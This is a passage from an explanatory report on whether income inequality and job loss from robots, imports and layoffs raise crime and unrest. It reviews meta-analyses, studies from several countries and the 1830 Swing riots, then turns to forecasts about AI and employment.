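| Standard error of the estimate | 4.8 | 0.08 |
| `t` | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| `df` | 200 | 10,000 |
| `r` | 0.174 | 0.025 |
| `SE` of `r` | 0.070 | 0.010 |

The two results have the same statistical significance, but the correlation in Study A is seven times as strong. Study B has enough observations to detect a very weak relationship.

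A simple average of the two correlations is 0.10. Most methods give precise studies more weight, usually one divided by the squared standard error, so Study B counts almost 50 times as much as Study A and the average falls to 0.03. This weighting makes sense if both studies estimate the same true effect. If the true effect varies from place to place, a "random-effects" average spreads the weight more evenly. *Do methods matter in the meta-analysis of partial correlation coefficients?* (Stanley, Cala and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 172 economic meta-analyses and found that true effects within a subject typically varied by about 0.16. With that much variation, the random-effects average of Studies A and B is 0.09 instead of 0.03.

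### Allowing for missing studies

Publication bias is the tendency for striking or statistically significant results to be published more often than null ones. It distorts the published results of small studies most. A correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant in a small study with a standard error of 0.07, but only about 0.02 in a large one with a standard error of 0.01. If journals reject null results, the small studies they publish will mostly be ones that overestimated the effect.

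Researchers can check for this by plotting each estimate against its precision. Without bias, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, with small studies scattered widely on both sides of the average. The matching regression is:

`r_i = b0 + b1*SE_i + e_i`

The slope `b1` measures how much estimates grow as studies get less precise, which is a sign of publication bias. The intercept `b0` is the correlation expected from a perfectly precise study, and is used as the corrected effect. Suppose three studies have correlations of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.15, with standard errors of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. The slope is then 1 and the corrected effect is 0.05, less than half the simple average of 0.11.

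Haghnejad and Farahati explain that this correction tends to be too large when a real effect exists. In that case, they recommend a version that uses the squared standard error, which gives about 0.07 for the same three studies. Other methods, called selection models, estimate how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a null one. The methods can disagree, and Haghnejad and Farahati warn that researchers may pick whichever gives the answer they expected. One remedy is to average many models, giving more weight to those that predict the data better.

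Small studies can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons. A comparison of 22 countries has far fewer observations than a panel of 2,000 municipalities, and it may find a stronger correlation because it addresses a different question. In the regression, some of that difference would look like publication bias.

### A small average effect on crime

*Revisiting the Income Inequality-Crime Puzzle* (Pazzona, 2024) applied these methods to crime, using 1,341 estimates from 43 studies in economics journals. That is about 31 estimates per study, so there was much less independent evidence than the number of estimates implies. After correction for publication bias, the partial correlation between inequality and crime was between 0.007 and 0.123, depending on the method. Pazzona calls this statistically significant but economically insignificant.

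Squaring the two figures shows that inequality accounts for between almost none and 1.5% of the variation in crime that the other factors leave unexplained. Signs of publication bias were limited, so unpublished null results are probably not the main reason studies have found a link. Publication bias seems to be a bigger problem in research on lead pollution and crime, where a similar meta-analysis concluded that the bias had exaggerated lead's effect.

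Whether a correlation of 0.123 is negligible depends on the benchmark. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *The effect of inequality on crime* (2024), a review by an economics blogger, points out that the guidelines Pazzona uses classify correlations between 0.07 and 0.173 as small, not as zero. Three of the six estimates from Pazzona's preferred model fall in that range. Many other relationships that economists study are no stronger. In the survey by Stanley and colleagues, the median correlation was about 0.06, and more than half of the research topics had an average correlation below 0.1, a common threshold for a small effect.

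Pazzona also found that cross-sectional studies reported stronger links than other designs, which matches the contrast between comparisons of countries and studies of changes within them. *Income Inequality and Economic Growth* (2026), another meta-analysis, finds a similar pattern in research on growth. Cross-sectional studies tend to report more harm to growth from inequality, while fixed effects and instrumental variables tend to give more positive estimates in panel data. Places also differ in ways that have nothing to do with inequality, which could explain both patterns.

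Estimates were also lower when studies controlled for income or poverty, and higher when they controlled for unemployment and policing. The lower estimates may mean that some of the apparent effect of inequality is an effect of poverty, or that controlling for poverty hides part of inequality's own effect, as Rowlingson warned such controls could.

Studies that used victim surveys found stronger links between inequality and crime than those that used police records. One possible explanation is that police miss more crime in unequal places, which would lead studies based on their records to underestimate the effect of inequality.

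Property crime did not respond more to inequality than other crime did, which counts against Becker's model as the main explanation. Yet measures of inequality sensitive to incomes in the middle and at the top gave higher estimates than those sensitive to the bottom. Pazzona sees this as some evidence that richer targets encourage crime more than low pay from legal work does. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because richer targets should increase property crime most. The second finding is also hard to reconcile with the long fall in American crime while the incomes of the top 1% grew faster than everyone else's.

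### What a small correlation can hide

A partial correlation doesn't reveal how many extra crimes a rise in inequality would cause. To work that out, a researcher also needs to know how much crime and inequality vary after accounting for the other factors:

`change in crime per Gini point = r * (spread of crime / spread of Gini)`

Suppose the Gini typically varies by 1 point in each of two regions, while crime typically varies by 10% in the first and 50% in the second. If the correlation is 0.123 in both, each Gini point adds 1.2% to crime in the first region and 6% in the second. A 3-point rise would then increase crime by about 4% in the first and 18% in the second.

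An 18% rise in crime would matter a great deal to residents, so Pazzona's upper estimate is compatible with a substantial effect in places where crime is volatile. A correlation alone does not justify calling that estimate economically insignificant. The lower estimate of 0.007 would mean an increase of at most 1% in either region. Across the whole range of estimates, inequality explains little of the variation in crime between places or years.

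The other main objection is that Pazzona left out criminology and sociology journals. Three earlier meta-analyses by criminologists found higher correlations and no publication bias. Pazzona wanted to limit differences in theory and method between disciplines, but Sex, Drugs and Economics replies that the analysis could have controlled for those differences, as it did for other differences between studies. The blogger thinks the omission probably makes the effect look too small. That may be right, but the criminologists' higher correlations could also come from studies with fewer controls.

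### Why other reviews found more

In *Poverty, Income Inequality, and Violent Crime*, Hsieh and Pugh (1993) collected 76 correlations of violent crime with poverty or income inequality, from 34 studies of countries, American cities and other areas. All but two were positive, and nearly 80% of the positive ones were at least moderately strong. Homicide and assault seemed more closely related to economic conditions than rape and robbery were.

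These were raw correlations, which hold nothing else constant, and each related violent crime to either poverty or inequality. Because the two often occur together, a raw correlation with inequality can be mostly due to poverty. Suppose that across a group of cities violent crime has a correlation of 0.5 with inequality and 0.6 with poverty, and that inequality and poverty have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. The partial correlation between crime and inequality is then:

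`(0.5 - 0.6*0.7) / sqrt((1 - 0.6^2)*(1 - 0.7^2)) = 0.14`

Inequality accounts for 25% of the variation in crime before the adjustment and 2% of the remaining variation after it. Hsieh and Pugh's strong correlations and Pazzona's weak ones could therefore both be accurate. The raw correlations don't show how crime would change if inequality rose while poverty stayed the same.

A more recent meta-analysis of ten results from Europe falls between the two. The average correlation between inequality and crime was 0.171, which accounts for 3% of the variation. The link was significant in eastern and northern Europe, but weak or absent in the west and south. The researchers suggest that Europe's welfare systems protect people from the worst effects of poverty. That might explain why the average is low, but it does not explain the regional pattern well, since northern Europe includes the Nordic countries,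 which have some of the most generous welfare systems.

The size of the places studied also affects the correlation. One robbery or one violent family can change the crime rate of a small district, but such chance events largely cancel out across a whole country. Correlations across countries therefore tend to be higher than correlations across districts, even if inequality affects each person in the same way. A review that covers mostly countries will report a larger average correlation than one that covers mostly districts.

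Adding more studies also doesn't help if they all cover the same sort of country. Nivette (2011) combined cross-country studies of homicide in *Cross-National Predictors of Crime* and listed biased samples among the field's serious limitations. Neumayer made a similar complaint about research on robbery.

### Happiness and mental health

Meta-analyses can also test the psychological steps that might lead from inequality to social breakdown. If status anxiety harms people at every income level, those in more unequal places should be less happy and have worse mental health.

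Nicolas Sommet, a social psychologist at the University of Lausanne, found this argument convincing when he read *The Spirit Level* in 2014. According to the LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), he later found that the data supported it much less than the book suggested. He and four colleagues spent years gathering 168 studies with more than 11 million participants, and published the results in Nature in November 2025. To reduce publication bias, they asked the researchers whose work they had already found for unpublished studies.

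The abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* reports no average effect of inequality on happiness or life satisfaction. The odds ratio was 0.979, with a 95% range from 0.951 to 1.008, where 1 means no relationship. Mental health at first seemed worse in more unequal areas, but the relationship disappeared after correction for publication bias. About 95% of 768 alternative models gave consistent results.

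The finding on happiness agreed with Ngamaba, Panagioti and Armitage (2017), who had reported an average correlation of −0.01 in *Income inequality and subjective well-being*. The finding on mental health differed more from earlier work. *Income inequality and mental illness-related morbidity and resilience*, a meta-analysis of nine studies, had found more mental illness where inequality was higher, but the effect was very small, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.03, or 0.06 for depression.

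Sommet and colleagues found exceptions. In low-income samples, higher inequality was associated with worse mental health. Inequality was also associated with lower well-being where inflation was high, but with higher well-being where it was low. Both patterns also appeared in Gallup World Poll data covering up to two million people. The researchers conclude that inequality makes other problems, such as poverty and inflation, more harmful but is not itself the root cause.

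Sommet and colleagues rated about 80% of the studies behind the null result as being at high risk of bias, and a sample of 11 million participants can't correct for that. If unequal places are often prosperous in ways the studies don't measure, that prosperity could also hide some harm, as Gangl et al. argue it does for trust. Still, Sommet and colleagues judged the evidence for no effect to be more certain than the evidence for harm.

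Commentators have drawn conclusions of varying strength. Marginal Revolution introduces the abstract with "Some of us have known this for some time". Stats and Society goes further. Its post *The inequality book that shaped a decade is coming apart* says that inequality raises the risk of depression in poor societies but not in rich ones, though the abstract refers to low-income samples, which could also mean poor people in rich countries. Conversable Economist's *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026) is more careful, noting that no single study will settle the matter and that poverty can make people miserable even if inequality doesn't.

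The study mainly weakens the idea that inequality causes violence and distrust by making everybody anxious, since it found that people in unequal places are on average no less happy and no more mentally ill. Similarly, in the survey of 25 European countries, people did not feel looked down on more often where inequality was higher. But the study can't rule out an effect on homicide, because a small number of people commit most serious violence. In a country of 5 million, killings could rise from 50 to 100 a year without any visible change in average happiness.

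### Helpfulness, hostility and trust

Evidence on how people treat one another is less consistent. Yang and Konrath (2023) combined 100 studies of inequality and helpful behaviour, and found relationships ranging from negative to positive. Experiments on generosity also disagree. Xu and Marandola describe a 2015 study in which rich people gave less when they believed inequality was high. A 2020 study did not find this, and in another experiment the rich gave more to the poor than to other rich people.

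Xu and Marandola found clearer evidence of hostility. In several laboratory experiments, unequal payments led some players to cheat or to destroy other players' money, and they often felt justified because they were making things more equal. This fits relative deprivation better than Becker's model, since destroying someone else's money brings no financial gain. But Xu and Marandola counted how many experiments found an effect instead of averaging the effect sizes, and the players did not risk prison, as people who commit real crimes do.

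Researchers have done a meta-analysis of ethnic diversity and social trust, which treats trust in strangers separately from other kinds, but there seems to be no comparable one for inequality. An average for inequality would depend heavily on which study designs it included. For example, Olivera's estimate is negative with pooled data but slightly positive with fixed effects. Averaging the two would explain neither why people in unequal countries trust less nor what happens to trust when inequality rises. A useful meta-analysis would keep these designs separate and test whether studies covering several decades find more harm than those covering one.

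## Crime and unrest after workers lose jobs to machines, imports and layoffs

Studies of job loss don't have to measure inequality. They measure how crime changed after an event such as a factory installing robots or a plant closing. The Gini coefficient may not change after such an event, and it can be a poor guide when it does, as in the example of Millbrook and Overton. These studies test a narrower claim than the one about inequality, which is that people commit more crime, or riot, when jobs disappear.

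### Robots and theft in American counties

Liang, Sabia and Dave (2025), in *Robots and Crime*, compared arrests across American counties between 1993 and 2010, when factories were installing industrial robots to weld, paint and assemble. They measured each county's exposure to robots like this:

`exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs) * (robots per 1,000 workers)`

Suppose 10% of a county's jobs are in car-making and 5% are in electronics. If robots per 1,000 workers rise by 20 in car-making and by 4 in electronics, the county's exposure rises by 2.2 robots per 1,000 workers. Exposure hardly changes in a county where people work mainly on farms and in offices.

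A local slump could affect both crime and a factory's decision to buy robots. Liang and colleagues therefore based their instrument on each county's mix of industries in 1975 and on robot adoption in nine European countries, which American crime can't have influenced.

Each extra robot per 1,000 workers predicted by this measure was associated with 0.059 more property-crime arrests per 1,000 adults, an increase of 1.2%. Violent crime did not change detectably. The United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007 (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020, *Robots and Jobs*), so 1.2% is roughly the effect of the whole national increase over those 14 years. American crime fell steeply during the same period for other reasons.

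Acemoglu and Restrepo, studying the same shock, estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of Americans in employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The losses were about twice as large in the areas that got the robots, at 0.39 points and 0.77%, because the rest of the country gained from cheaper goods. The local figures are the better match for county crime data. They imply that each robot eliminated about six local jobs, including some in shops and building firms whose customers had less to spend.

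The estimated effect on crime varies a good deal with the period and the method.

| Robots measured | Period | Method | Change in property-crime arrests per extra robot per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 1993–2010 | Yearly data | +1.2% |
| European | 2004–2010 | Yearly data | +5.8% |
| American, with the European instrument | 2004–2010 | Yearly data | +4.6% to +5.6% |
| American, with the European instrument | 2004–2010 | Change from first year to last | +1.8% |
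| European | 2011–2016 | Yearly data | No clear effect |

Data on American robots by industry begin only in 2004. European adoption predicts American adoption almost one for one, so the jump from 1.2% to about 5% comes from the choice of years rather than the switch to American data. Liang and colleagues defend the higher figure with an earlier estimate that each percentage point of lost employment raises property crime by 4% to 6%. But if Acemoglu and Restrepo are right that local employment fell by 0.39 points, property crime would rise by only about 2% on that estimate. The lower estimates in the table therefore seem more believable.

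Arrests rose most in the year after exposure to robots increased, and by the fourth year the effect had shrunk by about two-thirds. After 2010, robots no longer reduced employment or affected property crime in these data. This is good evidence that robots had affected crime through job losses, since a connection that had nothing to do with jobs would probably have continued.

In the estimates for 2004–2010, arrests for burglary and larceny each rose by just under 4%, and arrests for motor vehicle theft rose by about 15%. The increase appeared among both men and women. It was 6.6% both for people aged 18 to 24 and for those aged 25 to 54, the age groups that lost the most work and pay. Older people did not contribute to the increase.

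Liang and colleagues estimate that the extra crime cost $322 million between 2004 and 2010, or around $50 million a year. They multiplied 47,319 extra arrests by $6,815, the average cost of a property crime. They used one of the higher estimates in the table, so the total is too large if the lower ones are right. But the total also leaves out crimes that didn't lead to an arrest, and police solve only a minority of thefts. Even ten times the yearly figure would be very small compared with the $4.7 trillion or more that they cite as the yearly cost of all American crime.

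Arrests also depend on the police, but the result held when Liang and colleagues controlled for police numbers and budgets. Data on reported crimes gave a result in the same direction. Evidence from China is less clear. One study found that robots reduced crime by creating jobs for less educated workers, while another, using similar data for the same years, found that robots increased crime. Liang and colleagues can't explain the disagreement.

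### Imports from China

Imports can replace workers much as machines do. American imports from China grew from $25 billion in 1991 to $300 billion in 2007, and counties whose factories made the same goods lost far more jobs than others. Beach and Lopresti (2019), in *Losing by Less?*, used China's exports to eight other rich countries as their instrument to keep changes in American demand from distorting the comparison. They then tested whether unemployment benefits, which each state sets, made a difference.

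They measured generosity as the most that a worker could receive over a full spell of unemployment, which averaged about $8,300. Their main estimates give this formula for reported property crime:

`% change in property crime = (2.7 - 2.0*g) * imports`

Here `imports` is the rise in Chinese imports per worker, in thousands of dollars, and `g` is the number of standard deviations by which local benefits exceed the average. Imports rose by $1,831 per worker in the average county. This should have raised property crime there by 4.9% with average benefits, 8.6% with benefits one standard deviation lower, and 1.3% with benefits one standard deviation higher. The effect disappears when benefits are about 1.4 standard deviations above average, or roughly a quarter more generous.

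Beach and Lopresti also divided counties into four groups by generosity, because a straight-line formula can create a pattern that isn't in the data. From the least generous group to the most, each $1,000 of imports raised property crime by 5.4%, 4.0%, 2.4% and 0.2%. The last two figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the steady decline supports the formula.

States with generous benefits might also have other policies that restrain crime. They had slightly more union members but did not differ clearly from other states in police or welfare spending. When Beach and Lopresti accounted for several such policies at once, the estimate barely changed, though it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also calculated that the reduction in crime would offset 11% to 28% of the cost of more generous benefits, which is useful but not enough to justify the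 spending by itself.

### Brazil's tariff cuts

Brazil opened its economy to imports in the 1990s, and some regions lost much more tariff protection than others because of what they produced. *Economic Shocks and Crime* (Dix-Carneiro, Soares and Ulyssea, 2017) found that crime rose in the regions with the largest tariff cuts and later fell back.

Lower tariffs changed several things that might cause crime, including employment, public services and income inequality. These changed at different speeds, and Dix-Carneiro and colleagues used the differences in timing to work out how much each could have contributed. They attribute between 75% and 93% of the increase in crime to the labour market, which leaves at most a quarter for inequality and public services together. This is one of the few studies to compare lost work and inequality as explanations for the same rise in crime.

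### Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs

Researchers in Brazil and Norway linked individual men's employment records to their criminal records. This can show who committed the extra crimes, which comparisons between regions can't.

Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022), in *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil*, studied mass layoffs, in which a firm with at least 15 workers dismissed a third or more of them within a year. Employers have less scope to single out troublesome workers when they dismiss a third of the workforce than when they dismiss one or two people. Britto and colleagues matched each dismissed man with a man of the same age, pay, length of service, industry and state who kept his job that year, and compared the two before and after the layoff.

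Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues (2019), in *Job Displacement and Crime*, conducted a similar study of about 361,000 Norwegian men, using workplaces that shrank by more than 30%. They left out women, who committed too few crimes to analyse.

| | Brazil | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Men studied | Aged 20–50 | Aged 18–40, at least two years in the job |
| Measure | Prosecutions | Criminal charges |
| All crime | +23% | +20% |
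| Crime for gain | +43% (includes fraud and drug dealing) | About +60% (property crime only) |
| Violent crime | +17% | A smaller rise than for property crime |
| Duration | At least four years | Strongest in the year of the layoff, then weaker |

The similarity is striking because the two countries differ greatly in poverty, violence and welfare. But the percentage increases are from low starting rates. Among 10,000 Brazilian men in these layoffs, courts would have prosecuted about 52 in a year even if they had kept their jobs, and losing the job added about 12.

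The damage may last longer in Brazil because one offence leads to another. The increase in first offences was largest in the year after the layoff and then slowly declined, while the effect on repeat offences kept growing. Crime also rose by 18% among sons who lived with the dismissed worker, but there was no detectable increase among brothers or male partners.

Britto and colleagues used machine learning to look for groups of men whom job loss affected more or less strongly. Job loss raised the risk of prosecution by about 7% for the least affected tenth of men and by 68% for the most affected tenth. The most affected men were young or had not been in the job for long. Education and pay made little difference.

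Layoffs did about as much harm in municipalities with a low Gini coefficient as in those with a high one, and about as much in peaceful places as in violent ones. Merton's theory and relative deprivation theory both suggest that losing a job should hurt more where other people are visibly rich, but these data show no sign of that.

Police may also watch unemployed men more closely, in which case prosecutions would rise even if crime did not. To check, Britto and colleagues looked only at cases in which police caught men in the act, because officers have less discretion in them. The increase was larger in these cases, at 134%, partly because they often involve robbery and drug dealing, which rose sharply after men lost their jobs.

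### Do the regional and individual results agree?

The county results for robots are larger than the layoff studies would lead one to expect. Over 1993–2010, Liang and colleagues estimate that one extra robot per 1,000 workers removed 11.3 jobs and added 0.059 property-crime arrests per 1,000 adults. That is about one extra arrest a year for every 190 lost jobs. An average adult's yearly risk of such an arrest was about 1 in 200, so each lost job added roughly as much crime as an average person commits. In other words, it doubled one person's risk, whereas the increases in Brazil and Norway were 43% and about 60%. (Liang and colleagues themselves give a figure of one arrest for about every 60 displaced workers, which would make the gap much wider.)

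Part of the gap may reflect people whom layoff studies leave out. A factory that buys robots may stop hiring, and a 19-year-old who never gets a job there doesn't appear in any record of layoffs. Layoff studies also leave out the sons of dismissed workers and the staff of shops that lose customers. People who lose work to robots may also have had higher crime rates than average beforehand. The county estimates may also be too high because places with many robots had other troubles whose effects the European instrument doesn't remove. The studies of individuals have better comparison groups, so they are more reliable about what happens to a person who loses a job. The county studies come closer to measuring the effect on a whole community, but with more room for error.

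### Money, free time or distress

Losing a job takes away income, gives people more free time and often causes them a lot of distress. Brazil's unemployment benefit rules help separate the effect of lost income from the effects of the other two. A dismissed worker who had claimed benefits after an earlier layoff could claim again only if the two layoffs were at least 16 months apart. Men laid off a few weeks before that limit are much like those laid off a few weeks after it, but only the second group could receive three to five months of benefits, worth about 80% of their old pay on average.

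During the first six months, crime was 21% lower among the men who had only just qualified for benefits, enough to cancel the whole effect of job loss. The difference disappeared as soon as the payments stopped. Benefits usually make people take longer to find new work, so these men probably had more free time, yet they committed less crime. Britto and colleagues conclude that lack of cash matters more than idleness. They think distress also plays a part, because job loss increased offences that bring no money, such as damaging property.

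Free time appears to have played a larger role in Norway. Offences other than property crime rose more from Monday to Friday, when the men would have been at work, than at weekends. Norwegian benefits replaced around two-thirds of earnings for two or three years, so fewer men would have been desperate for money. Property crime still rose more than any other type of crime, which suggests either that two-thirds of a wage is not enough for some men or that generous benefits don't remove every reason to steal.

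Evidence from Denmark raises more doubt about whether benefits reduce crime. Bennett and Ouazad (2018), in *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime*, followed Danes who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1990s. As in Brazil, crime jumped when people's entitlement to benefits ran out. But when Bennett and Ouazad used changes in the benefit formula to separate the effect of benefits from that of earnings, higher benefits did not significantly offset the effect of lost earnings on crime. Crime was lower while people were on "active" benefits, which came with training or other programmes, than while they received only money.

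These findings are compatible if the first few hundred pounds of support matter most. A Brazilian who narrowly misses the 16-month limit gets no unemployment benefit, whereas the Danish study compared larger and smaller payments to people who already had some income. However, the American results for Chinese imports also compare larger and smaller payments, and there more generous payments made a big difference. Short-term income support can prevent crime after layoffs, but its effect depends on what workers already have to live on, and brief payments may only delay the crime.

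### Theft or violence?

Property crime rises in nearly all of these studies, as Becker's model predicts it will when legal work pays less. The results for violence are much less consistent. Robots did not affect violent crime in American counties. Beach and Lopresti found that it rose by nearly 2% for each $1,000 of Chinese imports, but the estimate was unstable across versions of the model. In Brazil, losing a job raised a man's risk of being prosecuted for homicide by 32%. *Local Labor Market Conditions and Crime*, an earlier version of the study of Brazil's tariff cuts, also reports a strong effect on homicide and contrasts it with the findings from rich countries.

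The studies disagree partly because they classify robbery differently. Liang and colleagues count it as a violent crime, as the FBI does. Beach and Lopresti count it as a property crime, and Britto and colleagues, who found that robbery rose by 91%, count it as an economic crime. Classification doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Liang and colleagues found no clear increase in robbery even when they examined it separately.

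Violent crime rose after layoffs both in Brazil, where an unemployed man has plenty of criminal organisations to join, and in Norway, which has one of the lowest homicide rates in the Western world. This suggests that job loss can lead to violence even in countries that are not already violent.

A simpler explanation is that the effect is too small to detect in county data. Suppose 0.39% of a county's adults lose their work and each becomes 17% more likely to commit a violent crime, as in Brazil. If they started with an average risk, violent crime in the county would rise by 0.07%. Random variation from year to year would hide a change many times larger. The American null results therefore rule out a large rise in violence after robots arrive, but they don't contradict the evidence that individual men become more violent when they lose their jobs.

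### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The best quantitative evidence on machines and unrest comes from the "Captain Swing" riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Between 1830 and 1832, farm workers and village craftsmen carried out more than 3,000 attacks across 45 counties, burning barns and breaking threshing machines.

Farm labourers used to thresh grain, separating it from its husks, by hand with a flail, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-drawn machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used old farm surveys and newspaper advertisements to trace the spread of the machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

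Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, so Caprettini and Voth used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots. Before 1830 these parishes had no less unrest than others, which suggests that soil did not affect unrest until the machines spread.

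In a simple comparison, each recorded threshing machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, which is above the average of 0.31 riots per parish. An instrumental-variable estimate is much higher, at more than six riots per recorded machine. An effect that large is hard to believe for a single machine, but the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these (11%) had appeared in a newspaper advertisement for one. If the records include about one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is much more plausible.

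Part of the link between threshing machines and unrest is also automatic, because rioters could only break machines in parishes that had them. Rioters attacked 514 machines in the second half of 1830, about a sixth of all incidents. Soil might also affect unrest in other ways, for example if wheat farms relied more on hired hands with no other winter work. Caprettini and Voth found no sign that parishes with light soil had more farm workers or paid out more poor relief, but they had relief figures for only about an eighth of the parishes.

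The link between machines and riots was stronger where workers had few alternatives. It was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those closer to them, where a labourer could move to a factory job. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive because the soil instrument is too weak to use within these smaller groups of parishes.

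The riots also had causes unrelated to machines. The harvest of 1830 was poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. In an American Economic Association article, Voth compares the riots to a wildfire, arguing that something will always set off unrest, so the question is what made the country prone to it.

Riots seem to depend on local concentration much more than ordinary crime does. The Swing riots were more common in densely populated parishes and near the Kent village where the first one began, so the number of people nearby and the example of earlier riots both mattered. In Brazil, by contrast, a dismissed man was only slightly more likely to offend if many others lost their jobs alongside him, and the difference could be due to chance. A thousand layoffs spread across a country may therefore lead to about as much theft as a thousand in one town, but are much less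 likely to start a riot.

The Swing riots were not a lasting breakdown of order either. The army put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Caprettini and Voth note that women and boys could operate the threshing machines with horses, whereas later technologies have usually displaced smaller groups more slowly and often created skilled work.

### Lost work and trust

None of these studies estimates how job loss affects trust. Barone and Mocetti's work on technological change comes closer, but they did not measure job displacement. Gangl et al. found a link between unemployment and lower trust, but it was small and uncertain.

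Job losses could also reduce trust by increasing crime, but that effect is likely to be small. Suppose that 20% of people report a recent burglary or assault in their household, and that job losses increase crime by 5%, close to the highest estimates for the effect of robots in the United States. The share would rise to 21%, and by Olivera's European estimate trust would fall by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 10. Any large effect on trust would have to come from something else, such as losing workmates or feeling that employers had broken their side of a bargain.

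## What this implies for forecasts about AI and lost jobs

Theft follows job loss more reliably than any other form of disorder, but forecasts about AI seldom mention it. Most predict unrest, political violence or revolution.

### What the forecasters expect

In January 2026 Jamie Dimon, CEO of the bank JPMorgan Chase, warned in Davos that rushing into AI layoffs could cause "civil unrest" (Fore, 2026, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*). According to Fortune, he meant sudden, concentrated waves of job losses, and he suggested that governments and companies could work together to slow them.

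In June, Daron Acemoglu, who studied robots and jobs with Pascual Restrepo, asked what would happen if 30% or 40% of new university graduates couldn't find work. He answered, "Wherever that has happened in the past, you've had revolutions" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He added that revolutions are hard to predict. He also doubts that AI will put so many graduates out of work soon, since he estimates that companies can profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term.

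Peter Turchin, who looks for recurring patterns in history, predicted in the early years of ChatGPT that generative AI would deliver "a huge destabilizing shock" within about a decade (*When A.I. Comes for the Elites*). He thinks AI is more dangerous than earlier machines because it threatens educated people, who have the skills and connections to organise against a government. In an August 2025 article, *The overlooked global risk of the AI precariat*, Aziz expects recurrent anger at governments and warns of a "possible breakdown of civic trust".

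The economist Tyler Cowen said in May 2026 that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", although he expects it to change most jobs and thinks people will find the adjustment painful (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has moved towards this view. In 2023 he said that jobs were "definitely going away, full stop", but more recently he said that "jobs doomerism is likely long-term wrong" (Wilkins, *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode*). Executives' forecasts are weak evidence in either direction, because talk of mass automation can attract investors and reassurance can calm an angry public.

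The alarming forecasts will come true only if three things happen in turn: AI displaces many workers, the displacement causes hardship or wider income gaps, and these cause disorder. Such a forecast can be plausible at every step and still be more likely wrong than right. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 12.5%. At 80% each, it is 51%.

### Is AI displacing workers yet?

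AI systems can already do much of the work these forecasts cover. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) cites surveys in which 78% of organisations used AI in 2024, up from 55% a year earlier.

Official American data show no mass displacement of workers by AI so far. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI, while leisure and hospitality lost 31,000. Hiring has clearly slowed, but one would not expect AI to replace hotel and restaurant workers first.

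Job figures for a single month are also unreliable. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that officials cut their estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000.

The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the American labour force shrank by a million over the year. In November 6.9 million people were unemployed, which at a rate of 4.0% implies a labour force of about 172 million. If the missing million had all lost their jobs to AI and were counted as unemployed, the rate would be roughly 4.5%. That would be a real problem for those people, but not mass unemployment. Many of them probably left the labour force for other reasons, such as retirement.

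Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, wrote in July that he did not see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. Like McCrory, the economics blogger Noah Smith finds no detectable harm to the job market so far, but he says this could change.

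National totals could hide losses among young people, who hold many of the entry-level jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to study American workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 13% relative to that of other workers after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not have a similar decline.

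A later paper, summarised in AEI's *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse*, disputes that AI was the cause. It found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and that new graduates were already entering those occupations less often. Graduates with AI-relevant skills did better afterwards. The timing suggests that something else started the decline, perhaps higher interest rates or overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. But AI could still have made the decline worse later, so the two papers don't entirely contradict each other.

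The employment data mainly show that AI can be very capable for some time before many people lose their jobs. That is little reassurance about the next few years. Acemoglu's low estimate of what companies can automate rests partly on his view that current models do difficult professional work badly, and that view quickly became outdated.

### Wages, profits and wealth

Workers can keep their jobs even as the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, falls. Acemoglu and Cowen argued about this in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (July 2026). Acemoglu said that many studies show that automation lowers the labour share within firms and industries. Cowen replied that the American labour share has fallen only from 62% to 60% if you count the company stock that employees own, and cited a study of France that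 found no harm up to 2019.

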